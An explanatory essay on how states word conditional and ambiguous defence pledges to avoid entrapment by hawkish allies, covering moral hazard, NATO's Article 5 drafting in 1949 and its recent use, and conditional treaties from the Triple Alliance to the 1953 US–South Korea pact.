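# Conditional and ambiguous security pledges as guards against entrapment

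## Why a promise to defend an ally can start a war

A security pledge is one state's promise to help another if a third attacks it. States give such pledges in treaties and public statements, usually to prevent a war, since an adversary that expects to fight two states instead of one has less reason to attack. But a pledge can also cause a war, because a state with a strong protector may press its claims harder, provoke its enemy and bring on a war that the protector never wanted. Governments have tried to guard against this in the wording of their pledges. Some give a conditional pledge, which promises help only if stated conditions hold, usually that the ally did not start the fighting. Others stay vague about what they would do, or whether they would do anything at all.

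Each such arrangement involves a defender that makes the pledge, an ally that the defender promises to protect, and an adversary that the defender hopes to deter. In a mutual alliance, every member is both a defender and an ally.

### Extended deterrence and moral hazard

Extended deterrence means discouraging an attack on another state by threatening to come to its aid. It is harder than deterring an attack on oneself, because the threat is harder to believe. Brett Benson points out in *Constructing International Security* (2012) that few people doubt a leader will fight for his or her own country, but a promise to fight for someone else's is easier to doubt when the defender would be just as safe staying out. Much of the scholarship therefore deals with making promises credible. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two methods. Leaders can tie their hands,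 so that they suffer politically at home if they break their word, or they can sink costs in advance, for instance by mobilising troops.

The usual advice is to make defense pledges firm, clear and public. Benson notes that critics have blamed wars on Britain's vagueness in July 1914, the weak commitments to Czechoslovakia and Poland in 1938 and 1939, and Washington's mixed signals before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

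This advice leaves out how the ally will react. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the cost. The best-known example in economics is insurance, where a driver with full cover has less reason to be careful. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, treat an alliance as a similar contract, with military aid in place of the insurance payout. Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013), in *Ally provocateur*, explain how the hazard arises. An ally that counts on help expects to do better in a war, so it wants a larger share of whatever is in dispute before it will settle for peace.

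Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them, of which the ally holds 55 and the adversary 45. The winner of a war takes the whole territory, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Without help, the ally has a 40% chance of winning, so war is worth 30 to the ally (40 less 10) and 50 to the adversary (60 less 10). The adversary has a reason to attack because 50 is more than the 45 it holds. Now suppose a defender promises help that would raise the ally's chance of winning to 70%. War is then worth only 20 to the adversary, so it will not attack. But war is now worth 60 to the ally, which is more than the 55 it holds, so the promise has given the ally a reason to attack.

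Even so, war need not follow. An adversary that was certain the defender would intervene would rather concede 5 or 10 than fight. The danger is greater when the two sides interpret the same pledge differently. If the adversary sees only a one-in-four chance that the defender will intervene, it values war at 42.5. That is too low for it to attack, but it will concede no more than 2.5 to avoid a fight. The ally, certain that the defender will intervene, insists on at least 5.

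An emboldened ally may mainly bargain harder. Benson and colleagues note that a formal model by Yuen (2009) suggests pledges might make allies more demanding while having little or no effect on the probability of war. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay argue that some moral hazard can even help deter attacks, because an aggressor may hold back when its target, backed by an ally's resources, has become more willing to fight. That seems right when the protected state is resisting an aggressor, but it is less reassuring when that state wants to change the status quo.

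In Benson's account, the hazard shrinks when the defender cares about the ally's security and wants the same settlement of the dispute as the ally. It grows with the defender's power, because the ally expects to gain more from a stronger defender's help. Powerful defenders therefore have the most reason to word their pledges carefully.

### Entrapment and abandonment

Entrapment happens when an ally, relying on a pledge, brings on a war and draws in a defender that would rather have stayed out. Abandonment is an ally's failure to give the help its partner expected. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) made the two concepts central to the study of alliances, though Snyder credits Michael Mandelbaum with introducing them three years earlier. In Snyder's account, an ally can abandon its partner by breaking a specific obligation, leaving the alliance or going over to the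 opponent. His 1997 book, *Alliance Politics*, develops what he calls the alliance security dilemma, largely from European diplomacy between 1879 and 1914.

A state that fully backs its ally has less reason to fear that the ally will desert it, but more reason to fear being drawn into the ally's next quarrel. If it keeps its distance, the first fear grows and the second shrinks.

Not every war fought beside an ally is entrapment, and the word loses its use if it covers them all. Two other situations look similar from outside:

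- The defender may want to fight. It may care about the territory at stake, or it may see a chance to weaken a rival. The alliance then supplies the occasion for the war, or the company, but the defender would have chosen much the same course without it.
- The defender may dislike the war and still owe its help fairly. If an adversary attacks an ally that did nothing to provoke it, the defender is paying the price it agreed to when it signed.

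Rubin, writing on the ethics of alliances, calls this second kind of obligation a collective defence duty, a formal duty to defend an ally militarily when it suffers an armed attack. Rubin thinks a state may break even that duty if it reasonably believes that its ally is very likely to entrap it soon and it cannot reduce that likelihood. The test is demanding, and under it entrapment counts as a wrong done by the ally, distinct from the ordinary burden of keeping a promise.

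Entrapment in the strict sense thus needs an ally that starts a war and a defender that joins unwillingly. No court can force a state to honour a treaty, so an unwilling defender must have some other reason to fight. Benson and colleagues collect two from earlier work. The defender may value the survival of the alliance more than it fears the war, or it may fight to stop the ally from going over to another power. Either way, its preferences differ between peace and crisis. When it signs the treaty, it is willing to fight only some wars for the ally, but when war comes it fights the others too. An ally that foresees this has a strong incentive to provoke a conflict. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* argues that leaders may also join a conflict because they fear that standing aside would damage their credibility.

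These answers make it hard to tell an unwilling defender from a willing one. In his study of American alliances, Michael Beckley looked for cases in which an alliance dragged the United States into a conflict against its national interest. Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, replies that once leaders regard the alliance, and their reputation for keeping promises, as a vital interest, a war fought for the alliance's sake will look like one fought in the national interest. In her example, Korea, one argument American officials made for intervening in 1950 was that standing aside would damage their credibility with their partners in Western Europe. Secretary of State Dean Acheson also stressed South Korea's importance to the security of Japan, which American forces then occupied.

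The Korean War may well be a case of what Lind, with Beckley and Tongfi Kim, calls entanglement, meaning pressure to fight that a state would not feel without its alliances. Entrapment is the narrower case in which an ally's hawkish behaviour creates that pressure. North Korea invaded the South in 1950, and nothing in Lind's evidence suggests that an American partner had provoked the attack because it was counting on American help. The distinction matters for anyone drafting a pledge, because a clause that withholds help from an ally that attacks first may discourage provocation, but it does little for a defender that feels pressure to fight because of concern for its own reputation. The distinction also affects how common the problem appears. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021), in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, use a strict definition that requires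 an American commitment to have emboldened the partner, and they report that scholars have identified no American war that meets it.

### The deterrence-versus-restraint dilemma

The firmer a public pledge, the more it deters the adversary and the more it may embolden the ally, since both hear the same promise. Snyder describes deterring an adversary and restraining an ally as mirror images. A defender deters an adversary by threatening to use force against it, and restrains an ally by threatening not to use force on its behalf. A firm, explicit commitment gives the defender leverage over the adversary, while a weak and ambiguous one gives it leverage over the ally.

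Scholars in different parts of the field have given this problem different names. Benson credits Snyder and Paul Diesing with the term "deterrence-versus-restraint", from their 1977 book. According to Benson, Jervis (1994) called it "dual deterrence", because the defender has two parties to hold back, in *What Do We Want to Deter and How Do We Deter It?*, a chapter in a volume on the Gulf War. Fearon wrote about moral hazard in alliances and extended deterrence.

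Snyder notes that a defender has four aims to balance, because it wants to restrain its ally without alienating it and deter its adversary without provoking it. It might try sending different private messages, warning the adversary and discouraging the ally, but diplomatic channels leak, and someone will notice if the two messages contradict each other too much. Misjudging the balance in either direction is dangerous, and Benson (2012) warns in *Time Consistency and Entrapment* that it can bring about the war the pledge was meant to prevent.

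### The parts of a pledge

Benson treats a pledge as a conditional sentence rather than a yes-or-no commitment. The "if" clause names the trigger, the event that brings the obligation into force, which lawyers call the casus foederis. The main clause states what the defender must then do. In "if a foreign power invades your territory, we will send our army", the invasion is the trigger and sending the army is the obligation.

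The drafter of a pledge can vary both its trigger and its obligation. The trigger may cover any war the ally is in, or only a war that an outsider began. The obligation may be unlimited support, a stated quantity of aid, or whatever the defender chooses at the time. Benson doubts that a cap on aid, meant to limit the defender's risk, would hold. A defender that has entered a war has strong reasons to win it, and the ally knows this, so a promise to send only a little help may restrain neither of them.

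A pledge can also leave help uncertain even after the trigger has occurred. A probabilistic pledge is a public commitment under which the defender may or may not intervene, so both ally and adversary must allow for the chance that it will. This differs from a bluff, or from a firm-sounding pledge that nobody believes, because the defender is really committed to leaving the decision open. Many alliances do this by giving the final decision to an outside body, whose answer nobody can know when the parties sign.

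Benson sorted 259 alliances of the years 1816 to 2000, all of them meant to deter threats to an ally, by how far they bound their members:

| Kind of pledge | When the defender must help | Number of alliances |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | In any war, however the fighting began | 74 |
| Conditional | Only if a state outside the alliance began the conflict | 139 |
| Ambiguous | No automatic duty to intervene | 46 |

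More than seven in ten of these alliances limited the pledge in some way, and over half made it conditional, so the firm, unqualified promises described in textbooks are in the minority. An unconditional pledge can still be a considered choice. The Soviet Union gave one to Romania in 1948 to deter Germany, without specifying an act that would trigger it. Benson and colleagues suggest that states tend to choose this form when they think an ally can deter the enemy only if it is free to behave provocatively.

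The count shows what states wrote, but it is weaker evidence of why they wrote it. Benson argues that moral hazard explains much of the variation, but he grants that some pledges are incomplete because no drafter can foresee every incident. Vagueness can also have domestic causes. Benson remarks that Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, may have hesitated more because the public was set on neutrality than because of any plan to restrain France and Russia.

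Altfeld and Bueno de Mesquita argued in 1979 that an alliance is mainly a general signal that its members want similar things. If so, the wording of a pledge would change little, and a defender's choice of ally would matter far more. Benson and colleagues answer that later studies, which coded treaties by their actual obligations, found that different obligations went with different behaviour by allies and their enemies. If they are right, a defender can reduce the risk of entrapment by how it words the treaty.

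The same problem now arises for states that fear a rival's AI project. Governments might join forces to deter a rival from trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They would need a promise firm enough to stop the rival, but guarded enough that their most hawkish partner could not use it to start a war.

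## Leaving the response open: NATO's Article 5

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO in 1949, requires every member to help an ally that is attacked. Each member decides for itself what help to give, and the help need not be military, so the article does not commit them all to go to war, although many people think it does. A hawkish ally can therefore count on some help from its partners but cannot know how much.

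### What each member owes

The pledge applies if there is an "armed attack" against a member in Europe or North America, but the treaty does not define "armed attack". Alexander Crowther of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) explains that in international law the term usually means an operation that damages property or hurts people. In his examples, Russian aircraft or patrol boats that merely crossed into Finland would not qualify, but Russian troops firing on Finnish forces might.

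If there is such an attack, the members agree to consider it "an attack against them all". The legal scholar Michael Glennon, a former counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, takes this to mean that each member must view the attack as gravely as an attack on itself (Glennon (2022), in *The NATO Treaty Does Not Give Congress a Bye*). Article 5 also relies on Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which allows states to fight in individual or collective self-defence. Two days before the signing, the American ambassador to the United Nations said that an attack on one member would bring collective self-defence into play, with each party taking the action it thought necessary (Austin (1949), in *Reply Ambassador Austin*). The phrase thus gives every member legal grounds to fight but does not oblige any of them to do so.

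Each member must assist an ally that is attacked by taking "forthwith" whatever action "it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", to restore the security of the North Atlantic area. "It" refers to the individual member, so the French or Canadian government judges for itself what the situation needs. NATO's own explanation, *Article 5*, describes this as an individual obligation, which each ally can meet with any form of assistance and according to its means.

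A member still may not ignore the attack. In testimony that appears in Heindel, Kalijarvi and Wilcox (1949), *The North Atlantic Treaty in the United States Senate*, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the treaty created an obligation to help, but that "the extent, the manner, and the timing" were up to the honest judgement of the parties. Senator Forrest Donnell doubted that a real duty could be so loose. Clara Riedenstein, also writing for CEPA, recounts that he asked whether ten gallons of coal oil would satisfy Article 5 if Russia invaded Norway. Donnell thought it obviously would not, and concluded that the treaty would pull the United States into Europe's wars automatically. On Acheson's reading, ten gallons would fail because no American leader could honestly think it was enough, but there are many possible responses between ten gallons and an army. Crowther allows members even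 more room, suggesting that one could vote to invoke Article 5 and then offer only rhetorical support. That is hard to reconcile with a text that requires members to assist the victim.

Accounts also differ on who decides whether an armed attack has occurred. Crowther describes a vote in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, where any member can block a motion to invoke Article 5. But Glennon reports that Acheson, in his letter sending the treaty to President Truman, wrote that each party kept this decision for itself. Acheson's reading fits the treaty better because the text mentions no vote, although NATO cannot act as an organisation without the Council's agreement. A veto would not stop willing members from helping on their own. Poland has announced that it would send troops to the Baltic states without waiting for Article 5, according to N1's *Trumpa pitali hoće li Washington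 braniti saveznike u NATO-u*.

Article 6 limits where an attack must occur for Article 5 to apply. Its 1949 wording covered members' territory in Europe or North America, the Algerian departments of France, occupation forces in Europe, members' islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer, and their ships and aircraft in the same area. This left out most of Europe's colonies. In 1949 France was fighting a colonial war in Indochina and the Netherlands was fighting another in Indonesia, and neither could use Article 5 to call for American help there. But the limit does not exclude an attack on a member's home territory, even if that member's war overseas led to the attack.

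Article 11 adds that members will carry out the treaty "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes" (United Nations Treaty Series, 1949). The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Glennon argues that a process implies a choice, since deliberating would be pointless if only one result were possible. A legislature can therefore vote against sending troops without breaking the treaty, provided that the country gives some other help in good faith.

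### How the wording came about

The drafters of Article 5 had a much firmer model in the Brussels Treaty, which Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had signed in March 1948. If anyone attacked one of them in Europe, the others had to give it "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power" (United Nations Treaty Series, 1948). A government could still argue about how much was in its power, but it could not hold back its army by claiming that sanctions were enough.

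The European governments wanted American help to be equally automatic. According to NATO, all the negotiators accepted the principle of mutual assistance, but the United States refused to make an automatic pledge and had Article 5 worded accordingly.

The American negotiators had to consider the Senate, which would have to approve the treaty by a two-thirds majority. On 3 February 1949, Acheson and his adviser Charles Bohlen took the latest draft to Tom Connally, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Arthur Vandenberg, its leading Republican. The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes the senators' suggested changes as mostly inconsequential, except for those to Article 5.

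The four men met again two days later and spent almost the whole time on that article. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949), Vandenberg wanted to remove the words "forthwith", "military" and "as may be necessary". An alternative draft borrowed its language from the UN Charter, but Vandenberg objected that it left unclear who would decide what was necessary. Connally had consulted another senator, Walter George, and both expected trouble in the Senate if the treaty implied an automatic declaration of war. Connally said that because the United States was giving so much, it should insist on safeguards for Congress's power to declare war. Bohlen granted that the Americans were in one sense giving more than they would receive, but he thought the treaty could work only as a joint enterprise that every party entered willingly.

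By 14 February the senators' position had hardened. That afternoon the Senate had held an unscheduled debate on how far the treaty would bind the United States. The State Department's second *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) records that both senators now wanted Article 5 to make clear that there was "no obligation, moral or otherwise, to go to war". Connally even questioned whether the treaty should describe an attack on one member as an attack on all. Vandenberg would have kept that phrase, because the United States had already accepted it in the Rio Treaty, its 1947 defence pact with Latin American states. Connally then proposed a qualification that, slightly altered, became the central provision of the article.

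| Wording at issue | What the senators wanted in February 1949 | The treaty as signed |
|---|---|---|
| "forthwith" | Vandenberg: remove it | Kept |
| "military" | Both: remove it | Removed, but the text mentions "the use of armed force" |
| "as may be necessary" | Vandenberg: remove it. Connally: "as it may deem necessary" | "as it deems necessary" |
| An attack on one is an attack on all | Connally: "a threat to the peace of all". Vandenberg: keep it | Kept |

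The senators did not get everything they asked for, but changing "as may be necessary" to "as it deems necessary" gave them most of what they needed, because it let the American government decide what the treaty required it to do. Under the earlier phrase, a European government under attack could have argued that war was plainly necessary and that the Americans were breaking the treaty by holding back.

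Acheson had his own reasons to compromise without giving up the pledge. He told the senators that the treaty would deter an aggressor and also make France feel safer, against Germany as well as the Soviet Union. He doubted that the French would ever accept looser Allied control over Germany without such a pact. To reassure France, the treaty had to sound like a commitment, and keeping the phrase about an attack on all helped.

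The Brussels powers kept the firm European wording when they revised their treaty in 1954, in a text that NATO reproduces. Article 42.7 of the Treaty on European Union, in force since 2009, similarly obliges members to give aid and assistance "by all the means in their power" to a member state that suffers armed aggression on its territory. The EU clause does not specify military aid, and it has two qualifications. It does not override the particular defence policies of certain members, which protects neutral states, and it must be consistent with the commitments of members that belong to NATO. Under the clause, NATO remains the foundation of collective defence for those members.

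Most EU members therefore have a stricter written duty to one another than the United States has to any of them, yet they still rely mainly on NATO for their defence. An adversary deciding whether to attack has to consider which forces it might face, and American forces have mattered more than the stronger wording of the EU treaty, which does not bind the United States. This suggests that a powerful defender can leave its response open and still deter an attack, at least while others think it likely to fight.

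### Does the discretion guard against entrapment?

Crowther writes that American officials worded Article 5 very carefully to ensure that no aggressive European action could drag the United States into a war. This is a common reading, but he offers no evidence for it, and the records of February 1949 support it only in part. The senators talked about automatic war and about Congress, but neither memorandum mentions a European government that might provoke the Soviet Union because it was sure of American help. Donnell's example, a Russian invasion of Norway, involved no provocation.

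In July, Senator Arthur Watkins proposed a reservation, which Heindel and colleagues reproduce, stating that Congress was not "expressly, impliedly, or morally obligated" to declare war for another member and had complete freedom to judge each case. Like Connally, he wanted to keep a treaty from committing the United States to war in advance, whoever was to blame for the attack. The Senate approved the treaty without adopting the reservation.

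Two memoranda from the State Department's side do not show everything senators feared, and a wish to stay out of Europe's wars includes a wish to stay out of reckless ones. But the constitutional motive is better documented. Glennon traces it to 1919, when the Senate rejected the Covenant of the League of Nations partly because opponents thought it would let the League order the country into war. Article 6 fits Crowther's account better, because its limits kept the United States from having any treaty duty to defend most of its allies' colonies.

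Although it was written for another purpose, a clause that leaves the response open could in principle restrain an ally. In the earlier example of a disputed territory worth 100, full help raised the ally's chance of winning from 40% to 70% and gave it a reason to attack. Suppose instead that both sides expect the defender to send only weapons and money, which would raise the chance to 55%. War would then be worth 45 to the ally (a 55% chance of 100, less the 10 it loses by fighting), which is less than the 55 it already holds. War would be worth 35 to the adversary, which is less than the 45 it holds. Neither side would have a reason to attack, and the same is true whenever the expected help puts the ally's chance of winning between 45% and 65%.

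Article 5 does not fix the level of help, so allies and adversaries have to guess how much will come. An ally may still take risks if it expects an army, and an adversary may still attack if it expects the defender to send only token help, such as fuel. The freedom to choose helps the defender in a crisis, but it restrains the ally beforehand only if the ally believes the defender might do little.

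Members have this discretion whether or not the attacked ally is at fault. Glennon lists what a member can examine before it acts, including whether someone provoked the attack, how grave it was and who was behind it. A government that blames its ally for the war may conclude that mediation and sanctions are the necessary response, but the text leaves it equally free to do so when the ally is blameless. Any restraint this produces therefore comes partly from making innocent members less sure of help, a drawback that a clause about who started the fight would avoid.

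Legal freedom may also matter little once a war has begun. Glennon distinguishes a member's legal duty from its political one, and thinks that a government that did nothing after an unequivocal, unprovoked attack would default on its political duty even if it found a way around the legal one. An American president worried about the country's reputation would feel that political pressure however the treaty defined the obligation. A leader who wants to fight can also present a discretionary pledge as a binding one. Glennon notes that in 1966 the Johnson administration claimed that the Southeast Asian security treaty, SEATO, committed the United States to defend South Vietnam. Yet he writes that every mutual security treaty the United States signed after the Second World War had language showing that it did not require military action.

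Article 5 does not fit neatly into Benson's classification of alliances. It belongs in his ambiguous group if intervening means fighting, but it is not a purely probabilistic pledge, because every NATO member owes some help. Its trigger resembles that of a conditional pledge, because the duty arises only when a member is attacked. A member that invades its neighbour could hardly claim that the neighbour's lawful self-defence was an armed attack. But a member that taunts or threatens its neighbour until the neighbour strikes first is still covered, and its allies' only protection against entrapment is then their discretion over how to respond.

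### The discretion in use

Later American governments kept to Acheson's reading. After Vietnam, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which bars a president from inferring authority to use force from a treaty unless legislation specifically grants it. In 1977 Senator George McGovern wrote to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance about the effect of the country's defence treaties. In the reply, which Glennon quotes, the Carter administration accepted that the treaties created a legal obligation to respond to an armed attack on another party, but said that each country could decide the nature and scope of its response. It concluded that the treaties did not by themselves authorise the president to send forces into hostilities.

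NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the help went to the United States, the member that had insisted on discretion. Glennon's chronology shows how much judgement the process involved. On 11 September the Council condemned the attacks without mentioning Article 5. The next day it was not yet clear that the attackers were foreign, so the Council declared that the article would apply if the attack had been directed from abroad. It did not conclude that Article 5 covered the attacks until 2 October, after a briefing on the investigation, and it agreed on specific measures two days later.

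Each government then decided its own contribution. Britain joined the American campaign in Afghanistan on 7 October. The Bundestag, the German parliament, had given Chancellor Gerhard Schröder its approval on 19 September, but he announced that Germany would not take part in air strikes or send ground combat troops. Riedenstein reports that the Bundestag committed 3,900 troops only in November. She also points out that the European states sent forces to support the American campaign individually rather than through the alliance.

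The episode shows that members can contribute very differently to a war without any of them leaving the treaty. It is less informative about entrapment, because nobody could suppose that the United States had courted the attacks expecting German help. Turkey's experience is more relevant to a defender that wants to protect an exposed ally without backing a wider war. Crowther counts seven other occasions when members asked for Article 5, and in several the Council turned to Article 4, which provides for consultation. NATO members deployed Patriot air-defence missiles to Turkey in 1991, during the Gulf War, and again in 2012, as the war in Syria escalated. In 2003 the alliance gave Turkey a package of defensive measures. Such help makes an attack on the ally less likely to succeed and is of limited use if the ally wants to launch an attack itself.

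### Unity or doubt

The strongest argument for the open wording is that a stricter treaty might never have existed. Glennon thinks that an airtight commitment would almost certainly have failed in the Senate, and probably in other countries too. The wording has also let governments with different constitutions, armies and voters stay in one alliance. Crowther adds that a group of members could act when the alliance as a whole would not. If Russia attacked Finland on a small scale, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Sweden might send troops while the United States supplied intelligence and transport.

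The argument against leaving the response open is that deterrence works best when punishment is swift and certain, as Glennon also acknowledges, and Article 5 guarantees neither. This became more pressing in June 2025, when President Donald Trump seemed unsure of the commitment. On his way to the NATO summit in The Hague, he told reporters that whether he was committed to Article 5 depended on the definition. Legally he had a point, since members can decide how to respond. But he had been asked whether he would stand by his allies, and the 1949 drafters had tried to leave no doubt that members would give some help.

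NATO's leaders have since tried to remove the doubt with stronger language than the treaty's. At their July 2026 summit in Ankara, they reaffirmed an "ironclad commitment" to collective defence under Article 5 and repeated that an attack on one is an attack on all, as quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO allies reaffirm commitment to Article 5 of Washington Treaty*. The declaration reassures allies about the members' intentions, but an "ironclad" commitment to Article 5 still leaves open what each member would send.

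A month later, the Pentagon sent its allies a questionnaire as part of a review of American forces in Europe. Daalder (2026), a former American ambassador to NATO, writes in *This is How NATO Dies* that the Pentagon asked each government whether it had been "publicly supportive" of Trump's foreign policy, and hinted that the answers would affect where American troops stayed. He argues that this weakens collective defence and divides the allies. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, denied that the questionnaire was meant to impose conditions, though he wanted American access to European bases to be predictable, according to Digi24's *Procesul de revizuire a trupelor SUA în Europa stârnește temeri*. Colby also said at NATO headquarters that the United States remained committed to the alliance, according to Voice of America's *Європа перебирає провідну роль у підтримці України*.

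The review arose from a quarrel in which European members, rather than the United States, kept out of an ally's war. France, Italy, Spain and other members restricted American use of their bases or airspace during the war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran. Article 5 does not oblige a member to lend its bases for a campaign outside the treaty area, but Digi24 reports that Trump threatened earlier in 2026 to leave NATO over the restrictions. By keeping out of the war, these governments increased the risk that the United States would abandon them, which is the trade-off that Snyder described.

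Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, defends a different kind of vagueness. In September 2026 he said that the alliance would never specify exactly what triggers Article 5, according to Fakti.bg's *Rutte*. On 2 December, according to Anews' *NATO chief says Russia knows alliances red lines on Article 5* (2026), he told reporters that NATO was always "a little bit ambiguous" about the article because it did not want the Russians to understand it too clearly, though he was confident that they knew the red lines. Rutte wants to stop Russia from working out how much sabotage or how many airspace violations it can get away with. His ambiguity concerns what counts as an armed attack, and it is compatible with complete certainty that NATO would respond to one.

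Trump gave a vaguer answer the same day when a reporter asked whether he was committing to defend NATO allies under Article 5. He replied, "They know what has to happen", and then turned to how much more the allies now spend on defence. ERR's *Trump hoidus NATO kaitsekohustuse kinnitamisest* (2026) contrasts this with a phone call on 29 November in which, according to the Polish president's office, Trump had reaffirmed the American commitment. ERR also cites the news outlet Clash Report's assessment that such uncertainty may keep allied defence spending rising but also give Russia an opportunity to test the promise.

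The 1949 wording seems a poor explanation for the present doubt about the American commitment. The operative phrase has been the same for more than 75 years, including periods when few people questioned that commitment. People are now less confident that an American president would make generous use of the discretion the phrase allows. The wording does make the doubt harder to dispel, because a president who wanted to do very little could claim to be honouring the treaty.

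The risk that one ally will draw the others into a war also remains. In November 2026 three Russian cruise missiles came down in south-eastern Poland, and the Polish government asked NATO to consider shooting down missiles over Ukraine that were heading for allied airspace. N1 reports that Germany was openly cautious, and Rutte acknowledged that there was no consensus. TVN24's *Donald Trump pytany o artykuł 5. NATO* reports that Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, saw no problem with Poland doing so but warned that the war could spread. If Poland fired over Ukraine and Russia retaliated against Polish territory, the retaliation could well count as an armed attack under Article 5. Each of Poland's allies would then have to decide how much Poland's decision to fire should affect its own judgement of what action was necessary.

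## Limiting the trigger: pledges that lapse if the ally starts the fight

Article 5 limits the defender's risk by letting each member choose how much help to send. A conditional pledge instead restricts the circumstances that trigger it, so the ally and the adversary know in advance which wars the defender has promised to join.

In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, suppose the defender promises full help only if the adversary attacks first. The adversary would still lose by attacking. The ally would also lose by attacking, because it would have to fight alone, which is worth only 30 to it, less than the 55 it already holds. The condition therefore seems to solve the dilemma between deterrence and restraint, provided that everyone will agree on who started the war and that the defender really will stay out if the ally started it.

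### What a condition can specify

Some treaties make help depend on who was at fault. In the Triple Alliance of 1882, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy promised to assist a member that was attacked without provocation. Benson, in *Unpacking Alliances* (2011), points out that each member could judge for itself whether an attack was provoked, and that a member that blamed its ally for the war could stay out without breaking the treaty. He therefore groups these clauses with probabilistic pledges. In 1914 the Italian government argued that Austria-Hungary had started the war, and stayed neutral. Italy then spent months negotiating with the other side before it declared war on its former partners in 1915 (German History in Documents and Images, *Triple Alliance with Austria and Italy (May 20, 1882)*). The clause allowed Italy to stay out lawfully, but the negotiations suggest that Italy was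 also looking for the better offer.

Other treaties name the enemy, as the Austro-German alliance of 1879 did. In its first article, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Dual Alliance with Austria (October 7, 1879)*, the two empires promised to help each other "with the whole war strength of their empires" if Russia attacked either of them. If any other power attacked, the partner owed only benevolent neutrality, unless Russia supported the attacker. *Austro-German Alliance*, a newspaper report from when the two governments published the treaty, took the other power to be France. Austria-Hungary therefore did not have to fight France for Germany unless Russia joined in.

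The preamble called the alliance "purely defensive", and the governments published the treaty in 1888 to dispel doubts about that. A secret condition can restrain an ally, who knows about it, but a pledge can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it too. The German emperor had privately told the tsar about the treaty within a month of its conclusion, so Russia knew before publication.

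A drafter can also name the war that the pledge excludes. Under the 1887 treaty between Germany and Russia, Russia did not have to help Germany if Germany attacked France (*Reinsurance Treaty, 18 June 1887*).

The Anglo-Japanese alliance of 1902 made the duty to fight depend on the number of enemies. According to FCDO's *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Japan relative to China and Corea* (1902), the British foreign ministry's copy of the text, if one party was at war with a single power in defence of its interests in China or Korea, the other would stay neutral and try to keep other powers out. If another power joined the enemy, the neutral party would enter the war.

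Two years later Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, and Britain stayed neutral. When the allies renewed their treaty in August 1905, with the war still going on, Britain promised to stay neutral unless another power joined the war against Japan ("The World and Japan" Database, 1905).

Britain's pledge depended on how many enemies Japan faced, so nobody had to decide who started the war between Japan and Russia. The condition kept Britain out but did little to restrain Japan. It discouraged France, Russia's ally, from intervening, which left Japan free to fight Russia without facing a second enemy. A condition can thus protect the defender from entrapment and still make war more attractive to the ally.

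A pledge can also be limited to certain territory, as NATO's is by Article 6 of its treaty, or to a certain settlement. Benson cites the 1856 agreement by Austria, France and Britain to defend the peace terms that had ended the Crimean War. They owed no help to a member that tried to gain more than those terms gave it. In a few alliances, the trigger is the enemy's refusal of a stated demand. In 1832, Britain and France agreed to use force against Dutch troops in Belgium if the Netherlands did not withdraw them. The demand limited what either partner could fight for, and the commitment ended once the Dutch troops were out of Belgium.

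These conditions require the defender to establish quite different facts:

| Condition | Example | What the defender must establish |
|---|---|---|
| The attack was unprovoked | Triple Alliance, 1882 | Whether the ally provoked it |
| A named enemy attacked | Austria-Hungary and Germany, 1879 | Whether Russia attacked or supported the attacker |
| The ally did not attack a named state | Germany and Russia, 1887 | Whether Germany attacked France |
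| The ally faces more than one enemy | Britain and Japan, 1902 | How many powers are fighting the ally |
| The attack fell on covered territory | United States and South Korea, 1953 | Where it fell, and whose territory that is |

### South Korea and the threat to march north

The armistice of July 1953 stopped the Korean War but left the country divided. Syngman Rhee, South Korea's president, wanted to unite it, by force if necessary. The United States was willing to defend South Korea against another invasion, but not to join a war that Rhee started.

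This kind of danger rarely appears in the American records on Article 5, but it appears throughout those on Korea. In November 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote to Vice President Richard Nixon, who was about to visit Seoul. Dulles said in the letter, which is in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Vice President*, that Rhee kept announcing he would order an attack. Dulles wanted a written assurance that Rhee would not restart the war "on the gamble that he can get us involved".

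The United States and South Korea had signed a mutual defence treaty on 1 October. Each recognised that an armed attack on the other in the Pacific area would endanger its own safety, and declared that it would act "in accordance with its constitutional processes". The treaty covered only territory that a party already administered, or that the other party later recognised as lawfully under its control. In a report accompanying *Mutual Defense Treaty with Korea* (Eisenhower, 1954), Dulles explained that this was because South Korea controlled only part of Korea, and that an attack by either party on territory outside its control would not trigger the treaty.

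The Senate wanted this in writing. It approved the treaty on 26 January 1954, by 81 votes to 6 according to Time, and attached an understanding with two limits:

- Neither party had to help the other except against "an external armed attack".
- The United States had to help South Korea only if the attack fell on territory that Washington had recognised as lawfully under Seoul's control.

The first limit excluded a war that South Korea started, and the second excluded any land it captured in one. If South Korean troops had taken Pyongyang and Chinese troops had driven them out, the United States would have had no duty to help. Its duty would have been less clear if a counter-invasion had reached Seoul. Dulles's report implied that the United States would still have had no duty to help, but Rhee could have argued that the counter-invasion was an external attack on recognised territory.

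Washington backed up the clause with a warning to Rhee. In a letter that Nixon delivered on 12 November, President Dwight Eisenhower told Rhee that he could not recommend the treaty to the Senate if he thought Rhee might restart the war. Eisenhower also ruled out "assistance in any form" for a South Korean attack, and said he could not ask Congress for reconstruction money that would merely create new targets.

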